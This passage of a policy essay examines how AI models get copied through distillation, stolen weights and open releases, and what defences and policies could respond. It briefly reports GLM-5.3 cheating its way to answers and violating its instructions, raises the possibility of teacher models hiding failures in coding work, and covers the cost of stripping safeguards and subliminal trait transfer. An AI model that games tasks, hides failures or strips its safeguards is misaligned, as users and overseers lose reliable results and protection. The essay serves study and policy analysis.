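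The tests don't show that copying caused the weaknesses, because no one compared the same model with and without training on a teacher's outputs. The testers also aren't neutral, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai and NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI "dominates". Still, R1-0528's results would be unlikely if its developer had distilled American models and the model had inherited their caution.

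There are good reasons to expect that a distilled model would not inherit its teacher's caution. Some of a provider's protection comes from separate programs that block requests, and distillation does not copy those programs. A developer can also delete the teacher's refusals from the data before training. Even a well-protected copy becomes less safe if its developer publishes the weights. Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars. The committee also cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

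Weak safeguards can sometimes help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models declined to help. But Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions without anyone trying to jailbreak it. The model could have learned to cheat from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning or from a teacher model's examples, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

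### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student might also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. Researchers reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models.

Researchers told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They trained a student model on these, then asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal, 100 times each. Neither the instruction nor any mention of the animal appeared in the student's training examples.

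A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and up to 97.9% afterwards. The result depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells a model who it is. The table gives the highest score for each combination.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming the wolf, % |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 |
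| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1 |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0 |

The method of training mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

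W₀ is a matrix of original weights, B and A are two thin matrices whose product is added to it, and α controls the size of that addition. The rank, r, determines how many numbers the developer trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With matching Qwen prompts, the wolf score was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1, an open Meta model.

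These results make subliminal learning an unlikely way for Claude's hidden traits to reach a large Chinese model. In the experiment, the teacher and student were versions of the same model, whereas a company that distils Claude has a different base model. A large developer can also afford to train all the weights rather than use LoRA. The conditions are easier to meet for someone who steals a model or downloads an open one, has it write training data, and then fine-tunes another copy of it with LoRA. The explanation may not cover every case, because the effect also appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the original research, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

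Student models can also copy traits that do appear in the data, which is a more ordinary concern. The students that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 learned its style easily. A student trained on a leading model's coding sessions could likewise learn to take shortcuts or hide failures if the teacher did so and nobody removed those sessions.

### Whether an independent attempt would be worse

A copy might be less dangerous than a model that outsiders developed on their own. The owner of a stolen model has studied it for months and may know how it fails, which tricks work on it and how to recognise its output. The owner can also run the original against its own systems to find the weaknesses that the thief's copy would find, as defenders did with Mythos Preview. Stolen weights also retain the owner's safety training, and a thief who only wants a useful assistant has little reason to remove all of it.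 A developer starting from scratch might have no comparable safety research, and would produce a system that nobody else had studied.

This advantage shrinks as the copy changes. Once a thief has used enough reinforcement learning to make the copy surpass the original, the owner's test results no longer apply to it. A distilled model has less of this advantage from the start because it is a new system.

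The comparison also depends on what the outsider would have done without copying. A rival state with a million chips would probably build its own model anyway, so a copy could be the safer outcome, unless it gave the state a dangerous ability a year earlier. A group with 16 chips could not build its own, so without copying it would have no advanced model.

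## What could close each route, and at what cost

Developers can defend their own models against distillation and theft, while limits on open releases and chips depend on governments.

### Screening customers

Providers can check who their customers are and watch what they do. Anthropic looks for accounts that seem to belong to resellers or to people in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. It can require these users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also built classifiers, programs that look for requests typical of distillation, and it tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

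Banning customers over single requests would catch many innocent people. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, and 1.6 million of them come from copiers, which is about the daily average for Alibaba in Anthropic's latest count. A classifier that catches 99% of the copiers' exchanges and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1.6 million exchanges from copiers and 1 million from everyone else. Patterns across many accounts are more reliable, but they take time to appear, and copiers keep whatever they collected before the ban.

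There is little evidence that bans stop a determined company. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that argues for sanctions, notes that in the campaigns disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic counted much more distillation in September than in February, although it may have become better at finding it. It hasn't published an estimate of how much it misses.

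Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, doubts that anyone can suppress the resale market. He expects resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because the trade is so profitable. Prices support this view. If screening worked well, resellers should charge more for Claude than Anthropic does, but they often charge much less.

Honest customers bear some of the cost of screening. They have to hand over identity documents, and some will lose access by mistake.

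### Hiding the reasoning and altering replies

Providers can also make their models' replies less useful for training. Most already show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which helps protect the encrypted reasoning by preventing new API customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also isolated its models more strictly from one another. The drawback is that customers can't check hidden reasoning for mistakes, and developers with new accounts can't edit a conversation's history even for harmless reasons.

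Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning protects it only partly from distillation. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a small student model trained on commercial models' summaries did almost as well on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as one trained on an open teacher model's own reasoning traces. It learned much less from answers alone. A provider could protect its model better by showing only answers, but many people want the explanation too.

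One published method rewrites the teacher's reasoning before anyone sees it. Its developers reported that it cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly raising the teacher's, which seems to avoid this trade-off. But Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the rewritten examples had fallen from 240 words to two, which for a user is hardly different from hiding the reasoning.

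Other defences change how the model chooses its words. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, steers the teacher away from text that would improve a student. It estimates this with calculations on a small stand-in model, which makes it slow. Allouah and colleagues designed a cheaper defence called product of experts. It combines the teacher's probability for each token with the stand-in's:

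released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

A higher γ gives the stand-in more influence. Suppose the teacher gives the right next token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, while the stand-in gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With γ at 0.65, the right token's probability falls to about 0.48. The defence suppresses the choices that a weaker model wouldn't have made, which are the ones that a copier most wants and that customers pay for.

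Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with their open teacher and the same small student model. They trained one student on the teacher's unaltered replies and another with a method adapted to the defence, as a real copier would probably do.

| Problems and defence | Teacher's score, % | Ordinary student, % | Adaptive student, % | Time to generate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
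| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five. The teacher also lost five points, so the defence hurt paying customers about as much as it hurt a copier who adapted. Product of experts did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's score by seven points and the teacher's by nearly six. On MATH, a harder set of problems, each defence lowered the teacher's score by less than two points, but lowered the adaptive student's by only about two.

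A loss of five points would matter a lot to a company whose model is only slightly better than its rivals'. The defences can also make replies harder to read. Some of the reasoning produced under antidistillation sampling contained long strings of one repeated word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the reasoning produced under product of experts as clearer, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human check of 30 examples.

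Antidistillation sampling was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers used a smaller stand-in model and kept the same strength, the teacher's score fell to 21%. They had to retune the defence to bring the score back to 82%, and a provider might have to retune it for every new model.

These experiments may overstate how well the defences work, because Allouah and colleagues tried only a simple form of adaptation. But the extra running time would probably be smaller for a frontier model, since the stand-in would be tiny by comparison. The tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show how well either defence would protect the long programming sessions that Alibaba and others wanted.

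A provider could alter replies only for accounts it suspects of copying. Most customers would still get full-quality answers, but those suspected by mistake would get worse ones, perhaps without knowing it. Someone who relied on such an answer for medical advice or safety-critical software could come to harm. If the provider openly banned the account instead, an innocent customer could at least appeal.

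Some researchers are instead trying to mark a model's outputs so that its owner can recognise another model trained on them. This could provide the evidence that public accusations have lacked, though it wouldn't prevent copying.

### Keeping a model off the market

Copiers can collect very little from a model that its developer doesn't sell. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models, and unusual activity should be easier to notice among a few approved customers. However, contractors still got into Mythos Preview without permission.

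The American government briefly forced a wider withdrawal in June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, but three days later export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to switch Fable off for customers everywhere. On 30 June, the company announced that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese companies from distilling the two models, but only by keeping almost everyone else from using them too.

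Even then, copiers could turn to weaker models. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were collecting answers from Anthropic's Opus models that same summer. Eighteen days was also too short to hold back a company that could keep training on data it already had. The episode is clearer evidence of the drawbacks of a blunt control than of what a lasting one would achieve.

Safeguards on particular subjects can have a similar effect with fewer drawbacks. Z.ai gave up on getting hacking skills from Fable because of such safeguards, but its staff then chose other American models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. As long as several companies sell comparable models, copiers can use whichever is least protected. A single supervised project could apply the same safeguards to everything it sold, though honest security researchers would face the same refusals.

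A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue that pays for the next one. A regime that kept its best models private would have to raise tens of billions of dollars a year from taxes, its members or sales of older models.

The public would lose the model's help with research, medicine and ordinary work. A regime can limit this loss by choosing carefully who gets access. When selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical software, everyone who uses that software stood to benefit from the repairs. But overlooked organisations get no such help with their own systems.

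Outside scrutiny would also weaken. Independent testers found many of the weaknesses in Chinese models because anyone could download them. If a regime decides who may test its model, it can avoid its toughest critics. It could reduce this risk by giving outside institutes the right to test the model and publish their findings, though each new tester would be another possible source of leaks.

Even at that price, withholding a model doesn't stop others from developing similar abilities without copying it, as Z.ai did with exploit building.

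### Guarding the weights

Developers can make theft much harder, but the best protection is slow to build. The first detailed draft of a standard for RAND's top security level has a target date of 2028 or 2029. A regime that refused to train more powerful models until then might wait up to three years. Waiting makes sense only if the followers stop too, because three years is several times the usual Chinese lag, and leaders who waited alone would lose their lead long before the security was ready.

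The biggest drawback of strict security might be slower research, since staff would have to work on isolated computers and get approval for routine tasks. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development. If strict security had made that research 10% less productive, the company would have wasted at least $450 million of computing in six months. At that rate, a year's work would take over 13 months. A regime might accept the delay, especially if it wanted to slow down anyway, but a company in a close race would find it much harder to accept.

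A single project can spread these costs better than five companies can. It would pay for one set of secure buildings and hardware, and could hire the best security staff from all five. It would also hold fewer copies of the weights in fewer places.

Attackers would concentrate on the single project, however, and a roughly fivefold rise in its yearly risk of theft would cancel the benefit of having one target instead of five. A theft would also probably do more harm, because the project would hold the best model, whereas a thief who robs one of five companies may get a weaker one.

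An international project would have more insiders from more governments. Forethought's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members would help, since a thief would have to break into several countries' systems to get every part. But the project has to bring the parts together in some form to run the model, so it would still need to protect the computers that run it.

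### Limiting open releases

A regime could forbid its members to publish the weights of their strongest models, or require them to wait before doing so. The rule would not bind publishers outside the regime. Suppose every member waited 18 months, while Moonshot stayed outside and kept publishing models four months behind the frontier. Excluded developers would use Moonshot's models and be four months behind, so the rule would make no difference to them until Moonshot stopped publishing or fell further back.

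The rule would still hurt members. Cursor and Harvey built products on Kimi because they could download and retrain it, and smaller companies and universities depend on open models even more. If American and European developers stopped publishing theirs, these users would rely more on Chinese models.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou describes a similar approach, in which Washington supports domestic alternatives and bars Chinese models from some government purchases but does not ban them outright. These measures could reduce Chinese companies' influence, but more American open models would give excluded developers more to build on.

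A regime could also restrict the companies that run open models for others. The largest models need expensive servers, and many businesses rent access instead of buying their own. If cloud companies in member countries refused to host a banned model, its commercial use would suffer, but a group with its own server could still run it.

### American law and sanctions

The American government has so far done more to publicise distillation than to punish it. In a memo of April 2026, which Fudan University identifies as NSTM-4, the White House proposed to share information with companies, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Uren found this underwhelming and mocked the government for promising only to explore penalties.

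In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to anyone on the list. The administration did not go ahead, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October, it still hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to Zhou.

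In August, two senators from different parties introduced four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, deals with distillation directly. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

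Just Security sets out how the president could act without a new law. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued their distillation campaigns, it would stop American cloud companies from selling them computing for AI training and impose sanctions on the people and resellers involved. As a last step, it would block all dealings with the three companies. At each stage, it would tell the companies what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

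The first step alone would probably not achieve much. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says Z.ai was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. A company that hides behind resellers can query Claude without a licence. Chinese companies on the list have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on restricted business.

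Full sanctions would hurt more, but they would also hurt some Americans. Cursor's partnership with Moonshot would probably have to end, and companies that had built Chinese models into their work would need to replace them. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. China's Ministry of Commerce has already promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies over distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Uren thinks sanctions on particular companies are a more promising deterrent than pursuing resellers, but doubts that the Trump administration will take the risk.

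Prosecutors would also find it hard to charge distillation as trade secret theft, because courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Charges based on fake accounts and unauthorised access might fit better, but American courts can rarely reach defendants in China.

Lawmakers could outlaw distillation that breaks a provider's terms. Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, recommended such a law to Congress in 2025. Nathan Lambert has warned that broad rules would harm legitimate research. The s1 experiment, for example, depended on reasoning traces from Gemini. A university might forbid such an experiment if breaking a company's terms of service could be a crime, while companies in China would have little to fear from the law. A rule against using stolen payment cards, using false identities and secretly reselling customers' conversations would avoid most of this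 harm.

### China's position and the talks

Chinese experts present distillation as a standard technique that the United States has turned into a political issue. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, makes the legal case in *互学互鉴是技术进步的重要根基* (2026), an article in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Most major economies allow companies to take apart a competitor's product and learn from it, unless the result infringes a patent or similar right. Even patent holders must publish how their inventions work. Zhang therefore regards exclusive control of knowledge as an exception that needs strong justification.

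Wang Yuntao, an engineer at a research academy under China's industry ministry, objects to using state power to enforce a company's terms. In 第一财经's *蒸馏之争，争的是智能时代的发展权* (2026), Wang argues that Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned customers and then complained when they found another way to get access. Wang also points out that Nvidia used DeepSeek's R1 to generate millions of training examples for its own models.

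The Nvidia comparison is weak because DeepSeek's licence allows distillation and Anthropic's terms don't. Wang's argument about evidence is better. Anthropic published details of accounts and network addresses but nothing from the accused companies' models, and there is no agreed standard for deciding whether one model was distilled from another. Wang's academy compared models' answers and found that Chinese models resembled an American model much less than another version of that model did. This makes wholesale imitation less likely, but it can't rule out distillation, because a model built on a different base could learn a great deal about programming from the American model without giving similar-sounding answers.

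Many American companies share part of the Chinese view. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter defending distillation as a common way to improve and test models. Wang counts 25 signatories in July, and Zhang, writing in September, counts more than 270. According to Wang, the signatories distinguished distillation from illegal extraction, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to punish specific breaches of privacy or contract rather than restrict the technique. The American security agencies also accept that distillation has legitimate uses. The disagreement is over what counts as improper access and who should punish it.

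The US and Chinese governments have discussed this but not settled it. Talks in Chengdu in July produced no specific Chinese commitment. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit planned for Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

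Neither of these measures would restrict copying. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks modest and leaving out export controls, open models and access to American models. This would make it easier to cooperate on hacking and weapons, but leave a consolidation regime without Chinese help in closing any of the three routes. Wang suggests that future talks could define unauthorised large-scale collection and separate commercial disputes from security ones. An agreement against fraudulent accounts seems the most realistic start, since neither government openly defends them.

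### If chips were the main barrier

A regime could limit what copiers can do afterwards instead of trying to stop copying. A developer still needs chips on all three routes, though in different amounts.

| Route | Possible with few chips | Needs many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Collecting replies, fine-tuning a small model | Pre-training a base model, large-scale reinforcement learning |
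| Stolen weights | Running a few dozen agents | Running thousands of agents, developing a better model |
| Open models | Running the model, light fine-tuning | Training on the scale of Cursor's |

The limit would apply however a developer had obtained the outputs its model learned from, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out whose they were. Developers could also sell their models more freely, without degrading replies or asking customers for so many identity documents. The burden would fall instead on chipmakers, which would lose sales, and on data centres, which would have to accept inspections.

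American policy already relies heavily on restricting chip exports. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 14%. But it also describes smuggling, offshore data centres and Chinese customers of foreign cloud services. In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed its rules on sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

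Asia Times reports that tighter chip controls led DeepSeek and others to turn to distillation. Anthropic sees the same connection as a reason to tighten the controls further (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Both can be right about the effects, because scarce chips make a leading model's answers more valuable, and those answers let a developer do more with each chip. If distillation cuts the compute a copier needs to a third, a government would have to cut the copier's chip supply to a third as well to hold it back by the same amount.

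Chip limits would do little to stop a small group that only wants to run a stolen or downloaded model, since one or two servers are enough. They would also take time to work against China, which already has large numbers of Nvidia chips and makes its own. An export ban can slow the growth of that supply, but capping it would require Beijing to accept inspections of Chinese factories and data centres.
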